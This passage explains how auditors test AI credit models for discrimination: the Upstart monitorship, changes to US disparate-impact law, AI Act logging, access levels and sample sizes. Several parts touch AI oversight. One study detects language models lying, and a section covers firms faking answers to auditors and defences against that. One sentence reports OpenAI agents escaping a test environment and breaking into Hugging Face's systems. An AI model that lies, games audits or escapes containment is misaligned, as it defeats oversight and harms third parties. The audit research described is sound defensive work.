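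A hypothetical model sorts loan applicants into two bands. In both groups, 4% of the low-risk band and 16% of the high-risk band would default, so the model is well calibrated. The lender approves only the low-risk band, which contains 60% of group A and 45% of group B, so the impact ratio is 0.75. Among applicants who would have repaid, the lender approves 63% of group A but only 48% of group B. A critic could object that the model turns away creditworthy people, and a defender could reply that it is well calibrated.

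When groups default at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't satisfy all these measures at once, so the auditor has to choose one before testing. Calibration is easier to check than the share of good borrowers refused, because refused applicants have no repayment record.

### Testing for proxies

A close proxy is an input whose predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with a protected characteristic. The auditor has to find out whether the input predicts group membership and, if so, whether it also predicts default for reasons other than that correlation.

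The length of an applicant's credit history, for instance, is a good guide to age, since nobody aged 25 has a 30-year-old account. But it may also predict default among people of the same age, in which case it is not only a proxy for age. Lenders often limit the risk by capping such inputs. If the model treats every account older than ten years as exactly ten years old, it can't use differences beyond ten years to distinguish 50-year-olds from 75-year-olds.

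A model without proxies can still have a disparate impact. Income is a legitimate predictor of repayment, and a model that relies on it will approve fewer people from a poorer group.

### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

After finding a substantial gap, the auditor checks whether the lender could have avoided it. One method is to train many versions of the model with different inputs and settings, then measure the accuracy and gaps of each. Another is adversarial debiasing, in which a second model analyses the first one's disparities during training and feeds back corrections.

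Suppose the search produces a model that raises the lower approval rate from 45% to 50% and leaves the higher one at 60%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.83. Accuracy falls slightly, with AUC (the share of defaulter–repayer pairs that the model ranks correctly) dropping from 0.780 to 0.775.

Is that loss real, and does it matter? Developers often estimate accuracy by cross-validation. They split past borrowers into, say, five parts, train the model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The two models might score as follows.

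| Part used for testing | Current model | Alternative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.756 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.772 | 0.766 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.782 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.005 |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.775 | 0.005 |

The current model's results vary a lot from one part to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the standard error of the average is $0.015/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.007. A new set of five tests would have roughly a 68% chance of averaging between 0.773 and 0.787. The alternative's 0.775 lies inside that range, so one could argue that the alternative performs about as well as the lender could have expected from its current model.

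But the alternative did worse on every part, and the losses vary so little that the standard error of their average is about 0.0004. By this measure, the alternative is almost certainly less accurate on borrowers like these, and a lender could reject it.

If the standard error of the current model's accuracy had been smaller, at 0.003, the range would have been 0.777 to 0.783 and the alternative would have failed both tests. So the result depends on how uncertain the accuracy measure is, and on whether the auditor uses the uncertainty in the current model's accuracy or in the difference between the two models. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on which of these to use.

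### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart assesses and prices consumer loans with machine learning for banks and investors. Its model uses unusual information, including the applicant's education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center (SBPC), an advocacy group, reported that some lenders charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed the findings, and Democratic senators wrote to Upstart and other companies about their use of education data.

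That December, Upstart, the SBPC and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil-rights organisation, agreed to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm brought in Sentrana, a machine-learning company, and Bernard Siskin of BLDS, an expert on the statistics of discrimination. Relman Colfax names the parties in its public summary but does not say who paid for the work. Because Upstart was a party to the agreement, the strictest definitions of a third-party audit might exclude the monitorship, even though two of Upstart's critics helped appoint the monitor.

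Relman Colfax published four reports. The first, in April 2021, covered the law and the history of the dispute. The second, in November 2021, set out the methods and the first results, and the third, in September 2022, dealt mainly with less discriminatory alternatives. The last, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (March 2024), recorded the changes Upstart had made and those it had refused to make.

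Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and grouped them by graduates' average income instead. It also compared each college where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group with the average for such colleges. If graduates of one of these colleges earned 10% more than that average, the model treated it like a college outside this group whose graduates earned 10% more than the average outside the group.

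#### Access and scope

The monitor had far better access than most outside researchers get. Upstart supplied records of applicants and borrowers, its model's variables and the software that turned predictions into prices, so the monitor could train and test alternative models. It could also separate Upstart's decisions from those of its partner banks by testing only applicants who would have qualified with at least one bank if Upstart's model had approved them.

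The monitor, Relman Colfax, had to keep some of what it learned confidential. It gave the parties a full version of the third report and removed commercially sensitive material from the public one, including the definition of Upstart's accuracy measure. Readers of the public version can learn that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, but not the exact figure. The monitor did not examine marketing or loan servicing, and it reached no conclusion on whether Upstart had broken the law.

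#### Proxies and approval gaps

Relman Colfax, Upstart's monitor, found no quantitative evidence that any single variable acted as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables predicted well whether a person was 62 or over, but the monitor found no evidence that this was the main reason they helped to predict repayment. Upstart then wrote down its policy of capping time-related variables, and later tightened it on the monitor's advice.

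The finding is limited, as Relman Colfax acknowledged, because the monitor's method could not detect combinations of inputs that identify a group. A machine-learning model can combine inputs internally, so two that reveal little separately might identify a group together.

In the first quarter of 2021, Black and female applicants had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants had higher approval rates than their comparison groups. The monitor found similar gaps for Black applicants in data from the third quarter of 2021, and by Upstart's own figures, their ratio was still below 0.90 in early 2022. Differences in interest rates stayed below the monitor's threshold.

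Relman Colfax said that such a gap did not by itself prove a fair-lending violation, and that finding at least one was not unusual in its experience with other credit models. Its method still required a search for an alternative.

#### Two alternative models

The monitor trained many alternatives and ruled out most of them because they were too inaccurate or did not reduce the gap. It concentrated on two, Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart's measure of error, on which a higher score was worse, combined the risk of default with the risk of early repayment, which costs investors interest. Using five-fold cross-validation, Relman Colfax calculated a standard error of 10 points for the existing model. It decided to accept any alternative that was no more than 10 points worse and met the monitor's other conditions, such as not creating a substantial new gap for another group.

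| Change from the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

The profit figures are based on the assumption that the existing model's predictions were exactly right. Relman Colfax knew this was untrue, partly because the model overestimated defaults. The figures also leave out people who would have repaid but were refused by the existing model. Still, they show why the parties had different interests. Upstart earned a fee on each loan, so its direct income would have risen under either alternative, while the banks and investors it depended on would have borne the expected loss.

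Two further tests favoured Model 2. It was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone, which suggests it could have approved more people without lending to many who couldn't repay. In a separate experiment, the monitor trained a simplified version of the model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on borrowers from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of the later loans.

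That experiment would be strong evidence but for two limits. The monitor, Relman Colfax, chose which variables to drop by using data up to 2021, which included the later loans it then tested, and this may have made the alternative look better than it was. It also tested a stand-in for Upstart's model. Relman Colfax disclosed both limits and interpreted the result with caution.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so Model 2 was an alternative to a model no longer in use. Relman Colfax instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions and adopt any suitable alternative it found. Companies update credit models often, and an audit that takes longer than the interval between updates will have this problem even if everyone cooperates.

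#### The impasse

Upstart adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold and routine searches for alternatives. It also developed a search method based on adversarial debiasing but, citing operating costs, planned to use it for approval gaps only when the ratio fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax, the monitor, wanted Upstart to use the method whenever the ratio fell below 0.90, if it proved effective. The monitor did not validate the method before the monitorship ended.

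Upstart would not accept the monitor's rule for deciding when an alternative was accurate enough. It compared the alternative with its own model on the same data, as in the last column of the cross-validation table above, and rejected the alternative if the loss of accuracy was statistically reliable. It argued that the monitor's approach was statistically unsound and would make its models unacceptably inaccurate. A bank might tolerate some loss of accuracy, it said, but Upstart's business was selling accurate predictions, and its investors were highly sensitive to errors.

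Relman Colfax replied that a loss could be statistically reliable but too small to matter. Upstart had already accepted that its existing model's performance might fall anywhere within a range, so it had little reason to object to an alternative likely to perform within that range. Developers also tune the existing model to do as well as possible on one measure, so almost any alternative will do slightly worse on that measure. If a fairer model has to match the existing one exactly, lenders may rarely or never adopt one, however thoroughly they search.

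Neither courts nor agencies had set a numerical limit. Under Regulation B's official commentary, the test was whether the business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means, while some courts required an "equally effective" alternative. Relman Colfax knew of no closely similar case and accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, was right that statistical significance does not measure importance, but the standard error it used instead was not much better. A standard error shows how precisely accuracy has been measured, and it shrinks as the number of tests grows, so a lender with more evidence would have to tolerate a smaller loss of accuracy. Relman Colfax calculated that the 10-point margin would fall to about 5 with the 15 or more test results that Upstart used, although it thought 5 was probably too narrow. Model 2 would still have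 passed at the narrower margin, by 0.2 points.

Upstart's stronger argument may have been practical. It normally required a gain of at least 1 point to justify the cost of a model update, so it had some reason to object to losing 4.8 points.

A better rule would set the acceptable loss of performance in advance, based on what the lender tolerates elsewhere. Relman Colfax described lenders that do this. If they keep a model in service until its performance has fallen by 5%, they may accept a fairer alternative that performs up to 5% worse. An auditor can check this limit against the lender's own monitoring records, and the lender can't easily tighten the limit when it dislikes the result.

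### Colorado's tests for insurers

Colorado's 2021 statute on insurers' use of external data covers more than intentional discrimination. It also covers data and models that correlate with a protected characteristic and produce a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, if the outcome exceeds what the underlying insurance risk justifies. In September 2023 the state's Division of Insurance published a draft regulation that would have turned this into a numerical test for life insurers.

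Under the draft, an insurer would estimate each applicant's race or ethnicity from first name, surname and address. It would then use regression to compare approvals for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants, controlling for age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. If the difference was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to investigate which variables had caused it. A similar test would apply to premiums, with a threshold of 5%.

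A limit in percentage points can give a different result from an impact ratio. Approval rates of 96% and 90% would exceed the draft's limit, although their ratio is 0.94. Rates of 20% and 16% would fall within it, although their ratio is 0.80. The draft's limit is therefore stricter than an impact ratio where insurers approve most applicants, and looser where they refuse most.

The Division had still not adopted the draft in late 2025, when it extended its governance regulation to car and health insurers. That regulation requires insurers to document the tests they run for unfair discrimination but doesn't prescribe a method or a threshold. An examiner can see what an insurer did but has no official figure to judge it against, and two insurers with the same gap could reach opposite conclusions.

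### Disparate impact in US lending law

For decades Regulation B recognised the "effects test", also known as disparate impact. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing the test, and on 22 April 2026 it adopted the proposal largely unchanged. The CFPB had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", as quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026).

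According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already told Congress in the spring that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces ECOA against some lenders, has said that it will not bring disparate-impact claims "in any context". Proxy tests probably retain more of their relevance at the federal level than disparate-impact tests do, because using a close proxy for race is generally treated as intentional discrimination.

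The legal argument depends on the wording of two statutes. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying partly on a phrase about practices that "otherwise make unavailable" housing. ECOA has no such phrase and forbids a lender to "discriminate against" an applicant. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the FTC relies on this difference and on a 2024 ruling that courts need not defer to an agency's reading of a statute. Under that ruling, judges don't have to defer to the CFPB's new reading either.

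Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington in May (*Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, 2026), with co-plaintiffs including SolasAI and BLDS, whose statistician worked on the Upstart monitorship. The plaintiffs argue that ECOA itself permits disparate-impact claims and that the CFPB had no authority to remove them. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments run until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). According to the same source, an appeal is likely whichever side wins, and the Supreme Court may well agree with the CFPB.

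The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, whose lawyers include the LDF, filed the second case in federal district court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). For now, the new rule applies to lenders.

Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act applies to them. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to remove its regulations on discriminatory effects and leave the subject to the courts. The proposal was still pending in late summer, according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* (2026). Even if HUD adopts it, the 2015 ruling will stand. A bank could therefore use similar models for car loans and mortgages and face federal disparate-impact claims only over the mortgages.

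State law may still cover the car loans. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that apply to lending as well as housing and employment (Sheppard Mullin, *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*). New York's financial regulator has warned lenders that lending with discriminatory effects can still break state law. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a trade association for consumer lenders, lists Illinois and New Jersey among the states that have preserved or strengthened disparate-impact liability, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled.

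In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, maintained in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that federal agencies can't rewrite state civil-rights laws, and that protection against unjustified disparate impact remains enforceable, including for people seeking loans. The guidance creates no new duties, but Massachusetts has already obtained a settlement from the student lender Earnest over AI underwriting. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* cites that case in advising lenders to keep managing the risk. A national lender that stops testing for disparate impact because of the federal rule would therefore still be exposed to state enforcement in several of its largest markets.

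## The records and access an auditor needs

Suppose the woman whose car loan was refused complains fourteen months later, and an auditor has to find out what happened. The lender's system shows an estimated risk of 9% and a limit of 6%. To confirm the estimate, the auditor has to run the same model on the same data and get 9% again.

### Reconstructing one decision

Six kinds of record make this possible, and any of them can be missing.

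| Record | What it tells the auditor | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model produced the 9% | The lender refits the model every few months and overwrites the old file |
| Inputs | What the model received about her | The lender keeps the application form but not the credit bureau data it bought that day |
| Data lineage | Where each input came from, how software altered it, and which past loans trained the model | Developers prepare the data by hand and keep no record of the steps |
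| Threshold | That the limit was 6% on that day | Someone changes a setting and nobody notes the date |
| Human overrides | Whether an employee changed the outcome, and why | The reason is in an email or a vague comment |
| Logs | What the system did, and when | The system deletes old entries, or the entries lack an application number |

Some gaps in the records are hard to spot. An auditor might find the right model, enter the income from the application form and get 5%, which would have meant approval. But the lender's software may have been unable to confirm the applicant's income that day and used a typical figure for her area instead. The form can't show this, so the lender has to keep the values the model received as well as the originals. Credit bureau data are a particular problem because they change constantly, so a fresh copy bought fourteen months later describes a different financial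 position.

The records also have to link to one another. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the AI Act, recommends logging each prediction and giving every dataset and training run a unique identifier. An auditor can then trace a single refusal back to the model that made it and the data used to train that model.

Auditors can find it harder to establish what people did than what the model did. At the consumer lender that Guda and colleagues describe, staff used to review applications in several systems and leave unstructured notes, so the reasons for a decision could only sometimes be recovered. Better software only partly solves this. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs cover inputs, outputs and model versions but miss failures in how people delegate and oversee the work. For example, a log may show that a loan officer confirmed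 a refusal but not whether the officer opened the file.

### What the AI Act requires firms to log

The AI Act will require some of these records from December 2027, but it leaves much of the detail to firms. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks or substantial changes, and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act sets minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which must include the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result.

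A provider of credit-scoring software therefore has to decide for itself which events are relevant, and the stated purposes do not include explaining why a particular person was refused. A log of error messages and daily approval rates would help with monitoring but would be useless to the car-loan auditor.

Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Guda and colleagues note that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. If the car lender kept its logs for only six months, they would be gone by the time the woman complained. Banks may have to keep them longer, because Article 19 makes a regulated financial institution's logs part of the documentation it keeps under financial services law. Disputes can last longer than six months. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian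 court found the explanation inadequate in 2019, and the Court of Justice gave its judgment in 2025.

### Models from outside vendors

A lender that buys its model may never have had the records an auditor needs. It sends the applicant's data to the vendor and gets back a number. If the vendor has since updated the model, the lender may be unable to rerun the old version and may not even know about the update.

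In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow regulators accept that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology as proprietary, but they still expect someone inside or outside the bank to validate the model. They say sound practice includes understanding the model's design and development data, comparing its predictions with outcomes, and documenting any changes made to suit the bank.

A bank can do part of this without the vendor's help, by comparing predictions with later defaults and submitting test applications. But only the vendor can tell it which borrowers were used to develop the model, and the bank has to take the vendor's word. The guidance doesn't cover what a bank should do if the vendor refuses. It describes an inventory of models as common practice and documentation as helpful, but doesn't list the records a bank should keep about each decision.

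A lender can use its contract with a model vendor to get some of the records and access an auditor needs. It can ask for a version number with every score, notice of each update, and the right to rerun old versions. A large bank is more likely to get these terms than a small one.

### When several components share a decision

Language-model systems often split a decision among several components, and an auditor has to find out what each one contributed. In the system that Guda and colleagues describe, one agent coordinated four steps: checking identity documents, fetching credit bureau data, identifying the payment policy that applied, and deciding whether the applicant needed extra verification. The agent then recommended passing the applicant, rejecting them or referring the case to a person.

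To trace the agents' logs to individual applicants, the firm attached the case number to every request an agent made to another software tool. The firm had to modify and retest every tool so that it would accept the number and pass it on.

Even a well-linked log can show a system correctly applying an outdated rule. The firm's compliance team dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents kept applying the old policy while the new one awaited a person's approval. Internal audit noticed the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed. Each policy lookup now records the document's version and the time, so an auditor can see which policy the agents used.

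Guda and colleagues also prove that software can determine from the case number alone whether the record of a decision is complete and shows that the required controls worked. The proof assumes that every action passes through the layer that logs it, the log includes every field the check needs, the controls are correct, and nobody can alter the log unnoticed. They consider an action that bypasses the logging layer the main practical danger. A complete record can also describe a bad decision. The firm's audit records are confidential, so outsiders can't confirm how well its remedies worked.

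A language model may give a different answer when an auditor reruns it on the same application. If the auditor submits the saved application 100 times and the model rejects it 70 times, the original rejection was partly due to chance. This test requires the same version of the model, which an outside provider may have retired.

Many of these systems also search a collection of documents before answering, and a validator who measures only accuracy can miss faults in the search. Lunyakin (2026), in *Auditable by Construction*, compared search methods on 145 questions about company filings. Every method led to correct answers only 10 to 12% of the time. But 17% and 20% of the passages retrieved by two keyword-based methods were about something other than the company in question, while methods that followed a map of how companies and documents relate retrieved no such passages. A lending system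 with the same fault could judge one applicant partly on another's bank statements, and its measured accuracy might be no lower.

### Levels of access

Records show what happened, but an auditor needs access to the system itself to test what it would do in other cases. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The paper counts help from the developer's staff as part of the fourth kind, but the table here gives that help its own row because firms can provide documents but refuse interviews.

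| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows at the car lender |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any application the auditor submits | Raise the income and see whether the decision changes |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability behind each decision | See how narrowly an applicant missed the limit |
| White-box | The whole model, including parameters and intermediate values | Follow the calculation, or alter the model and test it again |
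| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documents and internal test results | Find out who chose the 6% limit and what they knew |
| Staff | Interviews and technical help | Ask why developers rejected a simpler model |

An auditor may have one kind of access without the others. For example, an internal auditor may have every document but never run the model, and a journalist may be able to submit applications without seeing any documents.

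Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors need at least black-box access. The training data and procedure show how a developer built the model, but they can produce many models that behave differently, so auditors need the finished model to see how applicants will fare. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. Black-box access keeps the firm's code hidden, and auditors can use the same tests on every lender's model because the tests don't depend on how the model works inside.

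Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too weak for a rigorous audit. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone can submit, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. If the car-loan model behaves strangely only for people who have recently moved from abroad and have no bank account, an auditor who doesn't think of that combination won't find the fault. Without further assumptions, finding no faults in a finite number of queries doesn't show that the model has none.

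They also point out that an auditor with only black-box access can't tell which part of a system produced a result. A filter that rejects applications before they reach the model looks the same from outside as a model that refuses them. The auditor therefore can't trace a problem to its cause, which makes the problem harder to fix. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to those tests alone.

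White-box access lets auditors use the model's calculations to search for inputs that make it fail, which is usually much faster than trying inputs one by one. Documents help them choose what to test. If the documents show that a lender's tests covered men and women but not age groups, the auditor can start by testing age groups.

Much of this evidence comes from image and language models, which have an enormous number of possible inputs. A credit model with twenty inputs is easier to test through queries alone, so white-box access probably adds less. The case for giving auditors documents applies fully to lenders, because queries cannot reveal why someone set the limit at 6%. Cen and Alur agree that black-box tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or practices. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the papers' titles suggest, and is mostly about how much an auditor should get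 by default.

### How many decisions to test

For some questions, the number of cases matters more than the level of access. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the difference between two groups' approval rates to within $E$. If the rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent cases needed from each group is about

$$n = \frac{z^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{E^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With both rates near 50% and a margin of 2 percentage points, this gives 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.02², or about 4,800 per group. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many, about 19,200.

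Many lenders have too few applicants from small groups for an auditor to detect small gaps reliably. If a lender receives 20,000 applications a year and 3% come from one group, the auditor has 600 cases from that group, with or without access to the model's internals. Even when those cases are compared with all the others, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, so a true gap of 3 points could easily be mistaken for chance.

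Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test that starts from a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a lender complies, the auditor has to find enough evidence to overturn that presumption, so a lender with few applicants will often pass for lack of data. They add that the rules for New York City's hiring law call for statistically significant results without specifying how to judge significance.

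With black-box access, an auditor can avoid some of this problem by submitting each application twice and changing only the name. If the change reverses 4% of decisions, roughly equally in each direction, about 380 pairs are enough for a margin of error of 2 percentage points, because the two applications are otherwise identical. This tests whether the name matters, but it doesn't measure the gap between real groups of applicants, who also differ in income and debt.

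### What more access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho measured this trade-off in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026). They trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied three resources: access (how much of the audited model was visible to the network), data (how many queries or transcripts it had) and computing (the size of the network). They ran each combination 64 times on three tasks.

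In the first task, the network estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. In the second, it had to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, it had to detect when a language model's reply was a lie. The last two tasks are scored by AUC, which here is the share of dishonest–honest pairs that the network ranks correctly, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

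| | Gap between groups | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | 4 large language models |
| Data tried | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Network sizes tried | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| More data | Error 4 to 10 points lower, with larger networks | Helped up to about 100 queries | Score up 0.17 without internals, 0.06 with them |
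| More computing | Error 2 to 10 points lower | Rarely helped beyond the smallest networks | Score up by at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |
| More access | Error 1 to 3 points lower | Score up from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Score up 0.13 from the first internal layer, 0.01 or less from each further layer |

Data and computing mattered more than access for measuring the gap between groups. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who has the outputs already has the relevant information.

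For swapped answers, the result depended heavily on access. When the network received only yes-or-no decisions, it did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Adding the raw score behind each decision raised the result by 0.08, and adding the internal layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still held details of the application that the later layers had lost.

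More data only partly made up for missing access in the lie-detection task. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals, 0.92 with just 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Scores also differed a lot between language models. With only the text of the replies, the score was 0.78 for one and 0.91 for another.

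The network scored much lower on kinds of lie it had not trained on. With the most data and full access, its average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data often made its scores on new kinds slightly worse. An auditor can't rely on a detector trained on ordinary false statements to tell whether a lender's language model is lying about its use of nationality.

The first two tasks used artificial data with only five inputs, and the auditors' networks were trained on over a thousand similar models whose correct answers were known. A real auditor seldom has such examples. The samples for the first task were also small. With 50 decisions from each group, a simple comparison of approval rates would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The exact figures won't apply to a bank, but the difference between the first two tasks probably will, because it follows from what each task requires.

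Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and firms could use such results in negotiations. If a lender refuses to open its model for a discrimination test, the auditor could accept a larger set of decisions instead. If the auditor suspects that the lender is faking its answers, more yes-or-no answers from the same source won't help.

### When a firm fakes its answers

Cen and Alur say black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. This is true only if the answers come from the deployed system. A firm that recognises the auditor's queries could send them to a model that gives more favourable decisions, or change some of the answers. If the auditor relies on past decisions, the firm could supply a selection that looks fair. A firm can also manipulate explanations, but false decisions are a bigger problem because auditors usually catch false explanations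 by checking the decisions.

Suppose the car lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, but changes enough of the answers it gives the auditor that the women's rate appears to be 55%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.92, and each answer still looks plausible on its own.

The easiest defence is prior knowledge, meaning anything the auditor knows about the system from a source the firm doesn't control. For example, if customers have shared their refusal letters, the auditor can resubmit their applications and compare the decisions. If the firm changes 5% of its answers at random, 100 such checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one mismatch. But prior knowledge takes work to collect, and a firm that recognises its former applicants can answer those queries honestly while still changing other answers. A mismatch may also mean only that the firm has updated its model, so an auditor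 relying on outdated knowledge may accuse an honest firm.

Attested records make it harder to swap one model for another. When the lender puts a model into service, it calculates a digital fingerprint of the file and lodges it with an outside party. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. Each decision log then includes the fingerprint of the model that made the decision. The calculation takes almost no computing time, but the lender has to keep every version, and a dishonest lender could record the right fingerprint next to the wrong model's answer. Special processors can prevent this by signing a statement of which program they ran, but they require extra equipment and trust in the manufacturer. If a vendor runs the model, it would have to take part.

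Cryptographic proofs require less trust. The firm publishes a commitment, which works like a fingerprint of its model, and supplies a mathematical proof with each answer. Anyone can then check, without seeing the model, that the committed model produced the answer. In principle, a firm could use the same technique to prove that its approval rates on an agreed dataset meet a limit, while keeping the model and the data secret.

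The main drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computation than running the model. The extra computation may be manageable for a scorecard or a small tree ensemble, but is much harder to manage for a language model with billions of parameters. Engineers also have to translate the model into a form that the proof system can handle. The proof shows that the committed model produced the answers given to the auditor, but not that the same model is used for decisions about real customers, unless those decisions carry proofs too. It also can't show that the inputs were true.

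### Trade secrets and privacy

Firms have reasons to limit access. A competitor could copy a model from its parameters, and Goyal and colleagues note that even black-box queries can be enough to imitate a model or extract some of its training data. Access can also expose personal information, such as the incomes and debts in loan files. The law sometimes supports limits on access. Cen and Alur quote a California privacy law under which businesses need not divulge trade secrets in risk assessments, and EU data protection law limits the handling of personal data to what is necessary and proportionate.

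Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of compromise. In one, a firm could let auditors test the model's internals remotely without being able to copy its parameters. In one version of this, the auditor develops the tests on a mock model and mock data, and the firm then runs them on the real model and data. Remote access is difficult to design because some combinations of results would let an auditor rebuild the model, so Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

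Auditors can also work in a secure room on the firm's premises, where they get full access to the model but can't take it away. International nuclear inspectors already work on site. On-site access gives auditors more freedom than remote access but requires more travel and time.

The third compromise is to bind auditors legally to confidentiality. Financial auditors already see confidential accounts under contracts and professional rules that penalize leaks. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make AI auditors no more of a leak risk than the firm's own staff, who may leave for a competitor. Upstart's monitor worked on terms like these, with wide access and some findings withheld from the public.

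Public authorities have stronger rights. Under *Article 74* of the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can get full access to a provider's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate, as far as its task requires. It can see source code only if this is necessary to assess whether the system complies, and only after tests based on the data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. That order suits a discrimination test, where the data matter most, but is less suitable when the authority suspects a fake, because it would first have to work through evidence that the firm may have prepared for it.

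Some tests make privacy harder to protect. A lender can replace names and addresses with codes before an auditor sees the files, but US auditors often need surnames and addresses to estimate race. The lender, or an intermediary both sides trust, could make the estimates and give the auditor only the probabilities. The auditor would then have to check a sample of the estimates against the original files.

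Negotiated access can also be very narrow. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Casper and colleagues want audit reports to state what access the auditors had, so that readers can judge how far to trust a clean result.

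## Audit frameworks proposed by researchers and standards bodies

A lender that wants an audit of its car-loan system has no single procedure to follow. Supervisors mostly leave the method to the firm, so researchers, standards bodies and professional associations have proposed their own. The proposals differ on who should do the audit, what the auditor should compare the system with, and whether the result is a public certificate or a file that few people outside the firm will read.

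### An internal audit before launch

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a company's own audit team examine a system while engineers are still building it, when the company can still drop the project. Outside auditors usually arrive after a system has started to affect people. The proposed process is called SMACTR, after its five stages. All but one of the researchers worked at Google.

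1. **Scoping.** The auditors review the intended use and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. The product team supplies its plans and confirms which principles it is working to.
2. **Mapping.** The auditors find out who built what, interview them, and start a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail.
3. **Artifact collection.** The auditors use a checklist to confirm that the documents exist. These include a model card, which describes a model's purpose and performance, and a datasheet, which describes how someone collected the data.
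4. **Testing.** The auditors try to make the system fail, and rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
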